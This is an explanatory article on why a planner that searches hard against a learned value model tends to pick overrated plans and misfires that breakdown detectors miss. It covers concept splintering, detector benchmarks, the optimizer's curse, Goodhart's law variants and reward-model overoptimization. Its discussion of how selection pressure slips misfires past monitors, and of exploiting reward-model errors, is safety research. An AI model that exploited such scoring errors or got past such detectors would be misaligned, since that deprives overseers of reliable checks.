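# Why strong optimization finds new situations that detectors of concept breakdown miss

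## What is a learned value concept, and what would show that it has stopped applying?

Many AI systems are planners, meaning that they search over possible actions or plans and carry out one that scores well. For goals such as "be helpful" or "make people happy", nobody knows how to write down the scoring rule. Developers instead train a model on examples that people have labelled or ranked, and the planner uses this value model, written U, to score its options. The usual example is the reward model used to train a chatbot. The true value, written V, is how good an outcome really is by the standard that people meant to convey with their examples.

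A value concept is a notion such as "happy" or "helpful" as U has learned it from those examples. U and V tend to agree on cases much like the examples, but they may not agree on cases further away. A situation in which U is high and V is low is a misfire. A breakdown detector is a safeguard that flags situations in which a learned value concept may no longer apply, so that the planner can stop, act cautiously or ask a person. The detector's reliability depends a good deal on where its cases come from, and a planner that searches hard for high scores produces an unusual set of cases.

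The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a toy case in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. An AI learns its reward from pictures of people. Every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written across it, and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad". Later the AI gains the ability to change the text on the pictures it produces, and some pictures show an unsmiling person with the word "happy". A value model based on faces and one based on captions would have given the same score to every training picture, but they give opposite scores to these new ones.

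Suppose the designers cared about the smile. A U that reads captions will then wrongly give a high score to a frown with a happy caption, and if changing a caption takes less effort than cheering somebody up, a search for high scores will find such images fairly soon. The training labels could not have ruled this out, because they would have fit equally well if the designers had wanted a program that reads text. In that case, the face-reading model would be the one in error.

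### Splintering

Armstrong calls this kind of failure model splintering. A concept splinters when features that always occurred together in training no longer do. Formally, a model M = (F, E, Q) consists of a set of features F, a set E of environments the model covers (each a combination of feature values), and a probability distribution Q that links some features to others. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, and Q encodes the gas law that relates them.

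A refinement of M is a second model, M′ = (F′, E′, Q′), that covers everything M covers and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy. It often has extra features. For instance, the van der Waals equation accounts for the volume the molecules occupy, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure is a single environment in M but several in M′, such as a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen. A map q links the two models by dropping the extra detail, so q(e′) is the coarse description of the fine-grained environment e′.

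If a reward R is defined on the old model, an extension of R is a reward R′ on the new model that matches R wherever R applied: R′(e′) = R(q(e′)). There may be many extensions, as an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky invented for a different purpose shows. Rubes are smooth red cubes that do not glow in the dark, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that do. A coarse model records only colour and texture, and R counts the red objects. Once the model also records shape and glow, R could extend to counting red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that do not glow, or to any weighted mixture of these counts whose weights add up to one. All of these give the same total on ordinary rubes and bleggs, but they can differ on a furred red cube. Counting red objects gives it one point, counting smooth objects gives it none, and a mixture can give it a value in between.

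Armstrong defines splintering in terms of natural extensions of the old reward R. A natural extension fits R closely and has a simple definition in terms of R and the new features, which must themselves be simple. A refinement splinters R if R has no natural extension, or if it has several that differ appreciably from one another. The definition excludes other extensions because "count every red object except this particular one" is also an extension, so if any disagreement between extensions counted, any new object would splinter any reward. New features don't necessarily splinter a reward. For example, if some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, the natural extensions still agree on all of them.

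The definition depends heavily on the words "simple" and "appreciably" but doesn't specify either one. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong concedes that the captioned faces have exactly two extensions only because people judge two features to be important. In another example, each training picture shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones, and the label gives the digit. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature, and many of them would be enough to sort the pictures. Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled pictures that come later. The split between top and bottom matters if those pictures show a zero above a one, but the split between left and right matters if they show digits with mismatched left and right halves.

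How common the troublesome case is also matters little under the definition. One furred red cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs has almost no effect on average accuracy, but it still splinters the reward.

### Four kinds of breakdown detector

Few detectors test directly for splintering. Most compute a familiarity score, which measures how closely a situation resembles the training data, and treat a low score as a warning. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives the formulas for eight of these detectors in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. It uses the usual term, out-of-distribution, for a situation unlike the training data.

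**Distance and density.** The simplest approach summarises the training data and measures how far a new case lies from that summary. Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training cases to score a case x as (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ), where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Density estimators instead estimate how densely training cases cluster around x.

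The captioned faces show what the covariance contributes. Suppose a smile is coded as +1 and a frown as −1, the captions "happy" and "sad" are coded the same way, and λ is 0.01. If half the training pictures are smiles captioned "happy" and the other half are frowns captioned "sad", a smile captioned "happy" scores about 1 and a frown captioned "happy" scores about 200, because the two features always matched in training. If the detector ignores the covariance and scores each feature separately, both pictures score about 2, because frowns and the word "happy" are each common in the training data. The detector catches the mismatch only if it has the right two features and tracks how they vary together, which is easy with two numbers and much harder with the pixels of a photograph.

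Another approach trains a network only on familiar cases and treats a large **prediction error** as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. An autoencoder compresses each input and then reconstructs it, so its error is the difference between the input and the reconstruction. In a system that acts, the network can instead predict the next state from the current state and action. According to Mittag and colleagues, the weakness of autoencoders is that they can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well.

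**Disagreement** methods train several models on the same task, each on a different resampling of the data, and use the variance of their outputs as the score. The variance should be low where the data determine the answer, and it is often higher where data are sparse. These methods miss mistakes that all the models share.

The remaining approach looks for **rival extensions**, different concepts that fit the training labels equally well. It comes closest to Armstrong's definition. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee proposed training a set of classifiers that all do well on the labelled data but give different answers on new unlabelled inputs, then choosing among them with a little extra information, such as a few new labels. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also learn several concepts that agree on the training data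 but disagree on unlabelled inputs. For the captioned faces, a successful method would produce one classifier for smiles and another for captions, and a person could then answer a single question to settle which the designers wanted. The method needs some unlabelled pictures in which face and caption conflict, or a world model good enough to predict them.

Strangeness and splintering are different, so a detector that measures strangeness will raise false alarms and also fail to flag some misfires. A car in a colour nobody has used before is unfamiliar but still plainly a car, and flagging it wastes somebody's time. Missing a misfire is worse. A detector's miss rate is the share of misfires it fails to flag, and this figure means little unless we know how the cases were chosen, because a detector could catch 99 of every 100 misfires in one collection and none in another.

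### Shifts that nobody searched for

Detectors can do well on cases that arise without being sought out. The best recent evidence comes from *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. In each environment, the researchers trained ten policies and froze them before fitting any detector. They introduced a fault a third of the way through an episode. The main results use the four faults that met their criteria in all six environments: noisy sensors, sensors that drop out, a sudden jump in all the readings, and a stuck actuator.

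Two precautions make the numbers more believable than most in this area. The researchers set the strength of each fault by measuring its effect on the recorded behaviour, without looking at any detector's output. They also compared each score after the fault with the score at the same moment in a fault-free twin run, which matters because detector scores drift even during normal episodes. When the researchers compared late scores with early ones instead, eight of the fifteen detectors seemed to find a fault in runs that had none. In the team's earlier benchmark, one detector fell from 0.90 to 0.54 on the main measure once the comparison was fair.

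That measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a faulty step scores as more anomalous than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the AUROC for seven of the detectors, and the share of normal steps each would falsely flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

| What the detector scores | AUROC | False alarms at a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
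| Likelihood of each step, forward against backward | 0.958 | 12.8% |
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.911 | 24.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 0.864 | 34.5% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.861 | 32.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% |
| Estimated density | 0.715 | 60.8% |
| Local divergence of trajectories | 0.630 | 82.9% |

The paper's own method performed best. It trains one network to predict each step forward and another to predict it backward, and flags steps where the contrast between the two is abnormal. It raised an alarm after 11 steps on average. A version with only the forward network did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that simpler version.

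An AUROC of 0.958 is a good result, although a false alarm on one normal step in eight would be hard to tolerate in practice. The "misses" here are also overlooked faults, with no value model involved, so the figures measure how well detectors notice change, not how well they notice misfires. When the fault was delayed observations, the best detector scored only about 0.68 in the lunar lander and Breakout. A reading from a few steps ago looks ordinary and is wrong only for the moment at which it arrives, so a detector that looks for strange readings has little to detect.

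### Optimization pressure

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues point out that an acting system, unlike an image classifier, helps create its own future inputs. A planner takes this further because it compares possible futures and picks one based on its score. Optimization pressure is the strength of that selection. One can measure it by the number of candidates compared, or by how far the selected outputs have moved from the distribution they came from.

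Best-of-N is the cleanest case. The system draws N candidates independently from some source, scores each with U and keeps the highest. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them. For best-of-N the standard formula is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula follows from each candidate's rank u, the share of the source's outputs that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so the highest rank among N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is therefore the average of log N + (N − 1) log u over that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

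For N = 512, the natural logarithm is 6.24 and the second term is 0.998, so the divergence is about 5.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This means selection has made a typical winner about 190 times likelier than in a single draw. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats, so reaching twice the divergence takes about 97,000 candidates.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. If the source produces only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, because selection can do no more than always pick the better output. The paper also showed that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N − 1) times the chance that two independent draws are identical. At N =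 512 that multiplier is about 523,000, so the error is below 0.001 nats if fewer than one in a billion pairs of draws are identical. Long written answers will often meet that condition, but one-word answers usually will not.

The fault experiments involved no comparable selection. A sensor does not drop out because a value model scores the result highly, and the researchers chose the faults and their strengths without reference to the detectors. Under best-of-512, a situation reaches the detector because U scored it higher than 511 others, and this selection favours overrated plans as well as good ones. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is a misfire and that misfires outscore everything else. Testing the detector on random candidates would mean checking thousands to find a single misfire. Best-of-512 would choose one about 5% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost every time. A miss rate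 measured on such faults or on random candidates therefore describes a different population of cases from the one the planner selects.

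## Why is the best-scoring plan likely to be overrated?

A value model can be right on average about every plan and still overrate the one the planner picks. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysts, who estimate the worth of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that each estimate was unbiased, meaning that its errors would cancel out if an analyst repeated the work many times. The recommended option still turns out worse than its estimate on average, an effect they called the optimizer's curse.

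The proof is short. Write U(i) for the score of plan i and V(i) for its true value. Let b be the plan that is truly best and w the winner, the plan with the highest score. Then

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because no plan scores higher than w. The last expression averages zero, since b does not depend on the scores and its score is unbiased. So the first expression, the amount by which the winner is overrated, averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if any other plan has a chance of outscoring b.

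### How the gap grows with search

The curse is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good. Suppose every plan has a true value of 0 and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With three plans, the highest score averages 0.85, all of it error. That average rises to 1.03 with four plans, 1.54 with ten, and about 3.24 with a thousand.

A standard argument shows how fast the largest error grows with the number of plans, N. For any positive t, exp(t × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all N plans, and each term of that sum averages exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms then shows that the expected largest error is at most (log N)/t + t/2. The best choice of t is √(2 log N), which makes the bound √(2 log N) too. The bound is 2.15 for ten plans and 3.72 for a thousand. It is loose for small N and tightens slowly as N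 grows. The expected largest error also grows slowly, rising by only about 1.6 standard deviations between a thousand plans and a million.

The curse is weaker when the plans' true values differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the planner picks the best plan 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21. The original paper printed 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases because of a simulation error, which made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a reader noticed the error. The old numbers still appear in later work, such as Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

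Shared errors also reduce how much the best-scoring plan is overrated. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the option with the higher estimate is overrated 75% of the time. If the errors always match, the chosen option is overrated half the time and the average overestimate is zero, because an error that raises both estimates equally doesn't affect which option is chosen.

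The same effect occurs in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever has most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which students bid for a jar worth 8 dollars and the winning bids averaged 10.01 dollars.

### Noisy options win more often than they should

So far every score has been equally reliable. A comment under Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example where reliability varies. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of their contents. One is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the nine labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the accurately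 labeled box. At least one of the nine labels will be above 50 about 94% of the time, so this draw was not unlucky.

When there are more candidates, a much smaller share of plans with noisy scores is enough to make the top-scoring plan likely to be one of them. Suppose that 99% of plans are familiar to the value model, which scores them with an error of standard deviation 1, while 1% are unfamiliar and have an error of standard deviation 3. Every plan has a true value of 0, so the unfamiliar ones are no worse than the rest. The table shows which plans score above a given threshold.

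| Score above | Share of all plans that clear it | Unfamiliar plans among those |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 in 40 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 340 | 54% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,060 | 97% |

A planner will rarely choose an unfamiliar plan when it compares a handful, but will almost always choose one when it compares several thousand, even though nothing in the planner favours unfamiliar plans. This is because a very high score usually requires a large error, and the value model's large errors are more common on unfamiliar plans. If those plans are also worse on average, choosing them more often does real harm.

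### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with what one believed beforehand. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that a plan's score has a normal error with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of its value is

μ + k(U − μ), where k = τ²/(τ² + s²).

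The factor k is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very noisy one, so very noisy scores shrink most of the way back to the average. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, a familiar plan with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5. An unfamiliar plan with a score of 6 and an error standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.6, so the familiar plan now ranks higher. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking doesn't change the ranking and only moves the forecasts closer to the average.

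This correction removes the curse. The shrunken estimate is a plan's average true value given all the scores. Because the planner chooses using only those scores, knowing which plan it chose gives no further reason to change the estimate.

The correction can be large in practice. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves a language model's prompts by testing several variants in each cycle and promoting the one with the biggest measured gain. The measured gains added up to a 29.4% improvement, a figure the paper calls optimistically biased. The measurement noise was larger than the spread of the variants' true effects, so k was below one half.

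All of this depends on knowing μ, τ and s. After setting out the remedy in the notes, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The question matters more after a search. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a Meta paper on large-scale online experiments, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so for selected cases. They propose separate shrinkage factors for each experiment to reduce that sensitivity.

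The two plans above show how shrinkage can go wrong. If the designers believe that the unfamiliar plan's error also has a standard deviation of 1, its score of 6 shrinks only to 3 and the plan still wins. The prior mean can also be wrong. If unfamiliar plans have an average value of −5, the right estimate for this one is −3.9, but shrinking its score towards the general average of 0 gives 0.6. Shrinkage works if the designers know how wrong the value model is on unfamiliar plans, which is what they are least likely to know. A planner can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimates.

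### Overrated, or actually bad?

An overrated plan may still be the best one available. In *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic forecast, and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for randomized experiments, between overestimating the chosen treatment and regretting the choice, and shows that the best correction depends on which of them matters to the decision-maker.

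A serious objection is that it doesn't matter if the best plan's score is too high. People who optimize with imperfect estimates usually do better than people who don't optimize. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the true value of the highest-scoring plan averages at least 0.46, while a random pick averages 0. A planner that only ranked plans, without forecasting how good they are, would also make exactly the same choices, and there would be no forecast for the results to fall short of.

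For many kinds of error, the best-scoring plan is still better than a typical one, even though it is overrated. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 512 plans then scores, on average, about 4.3 of those standard deviations above the mean. Half of that is error, but the other half is real, so the plan is about 2.15 standard deviations better than a typical one. Choosing from more plans would raise its expected true value further.

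This result depends on higher-scoring plans being truly better on average, all the way up the scale. That condition can fail even when the value model looks accurate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of only 0.4, but it has an irrelevant feature that the reward model rewards. The model gives the three outputs rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On random outputs, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88. Best-of-N then gives the following results.

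| Candidates compared | Chance of choosing the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little search helps because it usually replaces the mediocre output with the good one. With 19 or more candidates, though, the planner does worse than it would by picking at random.

Both kinds of trouble are called Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, two of which are relevant here. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the optimizer's curse. This happens with any inexact measure. In the extremal form, selection leads to a region where the old relation between the measure and the goal no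 longer holds. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Splintering, as with the captioned faces, is an extremal failure.

### Why the tails matter

Even purely regressional error can make search useless if very large errors are common enough. This depends mainly on how quickly the chance of an error falls as its size increases. Errors are heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while errors that follow a power law, where an error twice as large might be eight times rarer, are heavy-tailed.

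El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a measure equal to the true goal plus an independent error. They kept only the highest-scoring fraction of the options and asked whether score and goal were still correlated within that group. If the correlation goes to zero, they call it a weak Goodhart's law, since further selection is useless. If it turns negative they call it strong, since further selection does harm. These are their main cases:

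| True value | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades very slowly, and true value keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value levels off (weak) |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average of a random pick (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score remains an excellent guide |
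| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation turns negative (strong) |

Errors that follow a power law can make the correlation negative. A bad plan needs a larger error than a good one to clear a high bar, and power-law errors that exceed a threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold. Bad plans that clear the bar therefore tend to clear it by more, so the very highest scores go disproportionately to bad plans.

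El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for the dangerous cases. Selection may start to backfire when the fraction of options kept falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal before any selection. This threshold is about half of the options at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14% at 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and best-of-512 would require an even higher one, since it keeps roughly the top 0.2%. The rule is rough and does not apply to normally distributed errors, but it suggests that a high correlation on ordinary cases is weak evidence that a measure will remain reliable when used to search for the best option.

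### A divergence penalty does not cure heavy tails

Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They hope this will keep the chatbot close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty is unreliable if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there are other distributions with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original.

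The construction moves a tiny amount of probability to outputs with extremely high scores. Suppose that under the original policy, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy that gives outputs scoring above t = 10,000 a total probability of one in a thousand raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and a probability of one in 100,000, the gain is the same, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The construction fails when the tail is light. If the chance of a score above t is exp(−t), the first new policy gains about 10 with a divergence of about 10 nats, and raising t does not reduce the divergence needed for that gain.

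If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence also has almost the same average true value as the original model. So a policy can have enormous reward, a negligible penalty and almost no gain in true value, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They proved that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also proved that, without any penalty, plans above a very high score are no better on average than random ones if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

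Reassuringly, if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average true value without limit. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 chatbot outputs, then searched for high-scoring strings. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. Using the best string from the search 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence about those two models in 2024, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

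A different penalty works better when rewards are heavy-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the usual divergence with the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm. This heavily penalizes a policy for putting even a little probability on very unlikely outcomes. In the example above, the policy with a penalty of 0.02 nats would have a penalty of about 13.8 under the Rényi divergence of order 2. They proved that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds how far the reward can inflate for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

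They also trained a small language model on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to ten, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value. With the usual penalty, the stand-in's score rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept rising. With the Rényi penalty, the stand-in's score usually rose and then levelled off. But the theorem only limits how much the reward is inflated. It doesn't guarantee that true value will improve, and the stand-in is a learned model with its own errors.

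### When the error depends on the true value

The reassuring result about light tails needs the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues show how much depends on this with a small example. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The value model scores every plan perfectly except the mediocre ones, those between −1 and 1, whose scores have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But only about one plan in a billion is good enough to deserve a score of 6, while roughly one in a thousand is a mediocre plan that gets there by luck. As the bar rises, the average true value of the plans above it approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better mediocre plans need slightly less luck, and this pulls the average to the top of the mediocre range.)

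El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case. The value model's error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst plans. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit. Checking the model's bias and variance on both good and bad plans would not reveal the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence between goal and error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the score, however goal and error are correlated. They call this case benign because the correlation between score and goal still fades to zero among the selected options, but does no harm. In their second case, the goal is exponentially distributed and the error follows a power law and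 tends to be large when the goal is small. The goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the score rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a thinner tail is not always safer when error and goal depend on each other. Both cases are special constructions, and they don't establish what happens when the goal is heavy-tailed too.

For today's reward models, dependence between error and true quality is probably a more realistic worry than heavy-tailed error. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality, quality would keep rising as outputs were optimized against a reward model, but experiments have found that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that large errors often come from features that people dislike. In the captioned faces example, among the pictures captioned "happy", only the frowns have inflated scores, and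 they are also the ones with low true value.

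## Why does the chosen plan get past a good detector?

Suppose a planner has a breakdown detector that catches 99% of misfires and flags only 1% of ordinary plans, which is far better than any detector in the fault experiments. One plan in 10,000 is a misfire. The scores of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while misfires score around 6, with the same standard deviation. The planner draws N plans at random, discards the flagged ones and carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains. The table shows how often that plan is a misfire.

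| Plans compared | Unflagged misfires, on average | Chance of carrying out a misfire | Same chance with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 58% | almost 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A million plans include about 100 misfires. The detector flags about 99 of them, leaving one on average. The best of the ordinary plans scores about 4.9, and a misfire beats that about 87% of the time. So on average 0.87 unflagged misfires would outscore every ordinary plan, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.87), or 58%.

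The detector misses 1% of the misfires among the candidates at every N, from the first row to the last. But the planner discards the misfires that the detector catches, so every misfire it carries out is one that the detector missed.

A detector with a 1% miss rate still helps, because the planner can compare 100 times as many plans at the same risk. For example, the risk reaches 1% at 10,000 plans, whereas without the detector it would do so at 100. This increase corresponds to about 4.6 extra nats of KL divergence.

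The chosen plan gets past a good detector because the planner chooses by score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives exact formulas for systems that generate many answers and use an imperfect check to pick one. If the planner picked at random among the unflagged plans, the formula puts the chance of a misfire at about one in a million, however many plans it drew. If it picks the top scorer, the chance depends on how often unflagged plans with such high scores are misfires. In the example, 0.04% of unflagged plans scoring about 4 are misfires, compared with 14% at a score of 5 and 98.5% at 6. Comparing more plans raises the winning score, which makes the winner more likely to be a misfire.

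### How much search a miss rate allows

Write p for the share of plans that are misfires and m for the detector's miss rate. Any of the N candidates could be the winner. Each has a chance pm of being a misfire that the detector misses, and it wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, counting a discarded plan as lower than everything. The exact chance of carrying out a misfire is therefore

N × pm × (average of H^(N−1)),

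where H is the chance that one random candidate scores below a given misfire, and the average runs over the misfires' scores.

Suppose a planner compares N plans, a fraction p of them are misfires, and the detector misses a fraction m of misfires. If misfires always outscore ordinary plans, the probability that the chosen plan is an undetected misfire is about 1 − e^(−Npm), which is close to Npm while Npm is small. Safety therefore requires Npm to stay well below one. A planner that compares ten times as many plans needs a detector with a tenth of the miss rate to keep the risk the same.

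Iyengar proved a related bound for random choice among accepted answers. An imperfect check lowers the success rate by at most N times its average rate of accepting wrong answers, compared with a check that never accepts one. A check can therefore look almost perfect in small trials and still severely limit the success rate of a large search.

The required miss rates quickly become hard to verify. To keep the risk at 1% with a million plans, the detector could miss only one misfire in 10,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test misfires with no misses. Collecting them by random sampling would require checking about 300 million plans, 300 times as many as the planner compares.

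Developers could find misfires faster by searching for them, but then the measured miss rate would depend on how they searched. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies a version of this problem in small language models, comparing methods that search for inputs that lead to a rare output with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

The miss rate also depends on what produces the candidates. Iyengar used a more thorough set of tests to identify wrong programs written for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by ability and the ranking by this error rate were nearly identical.

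Reward models showed a milder version of this. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger model's wrong answers more often than a smaller model's. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but pass/fail tests can't be corrected this way because they have no threshold.

False alarms, on the other hand, do little harm to a planner with many candidates. Discarding half of the ordinary plans in a pool of a million lowers the best remaining score by only about 0.14. So a much stricter threshold can be worth using if it catches more misfires. In Iyengar's tests with a coding agent, the best strictness depended on the number of attempts. Filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no other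 attempt to fall back on. Iyengar's allocation method selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

Adding detectors helps to the extent that their misses are independent. Two independent detectors that each miss 1% of misfires would both miss one in 10,000, but real checks often fail on the same cases. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a language-model judge with the majority of nine verdicts on a set of mathematics problems. The share of wrong answers accepted was slightly higher with the majority, 53.4% compared with 50.7%, because many wrong answers got past most of the judges. On a set of difficult science questions, switching to the majority cut that share by a quarter.

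As the number of plans searched, N, increases, the gains shrink while the risk of a misfire keeps growing in proportion to N. Going from 10,000 plans to 20,000 raises the best ordinary score by about 0.17 and the chance of a misfire from about 1% to 2%. Even if the scores of ordinary plans are accurate, the extra search isn't worthwhile if a misfire would lose more than about 18 units of value. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) analyzed the same trade-off for programs checked by imperfect tests. With the error rates measured for the model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

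The figures in the million-plan example are invented, and real misfires could be far rarer than one in 10,000. They might also score no higher than good plans, in which case selection wouldn't favour them and the risk would stay near one in a million. Designers can use the rule to identify which quantities they need to know, but for most planners nobody has measured how common misfires are, let alone how often detectors miss the highest-scoring ones.

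### Subtracting a penalty for novelty

A designer might instead keep every plan and penalize those that look unfamiliar. The planner then maximizes U − cD, where D is the detector's reading of how unfamiliar a plan is and c sets the size of the penalty.

If D can only be 0 or 1, this changes almost nothing. With a penalty of 20, a typical flagged misfire drops from 6 to −14, while an unflagged one stays at 6. The planner never picks the flagged plans, just as if it had discarded them, so the risks are the same as in the table.

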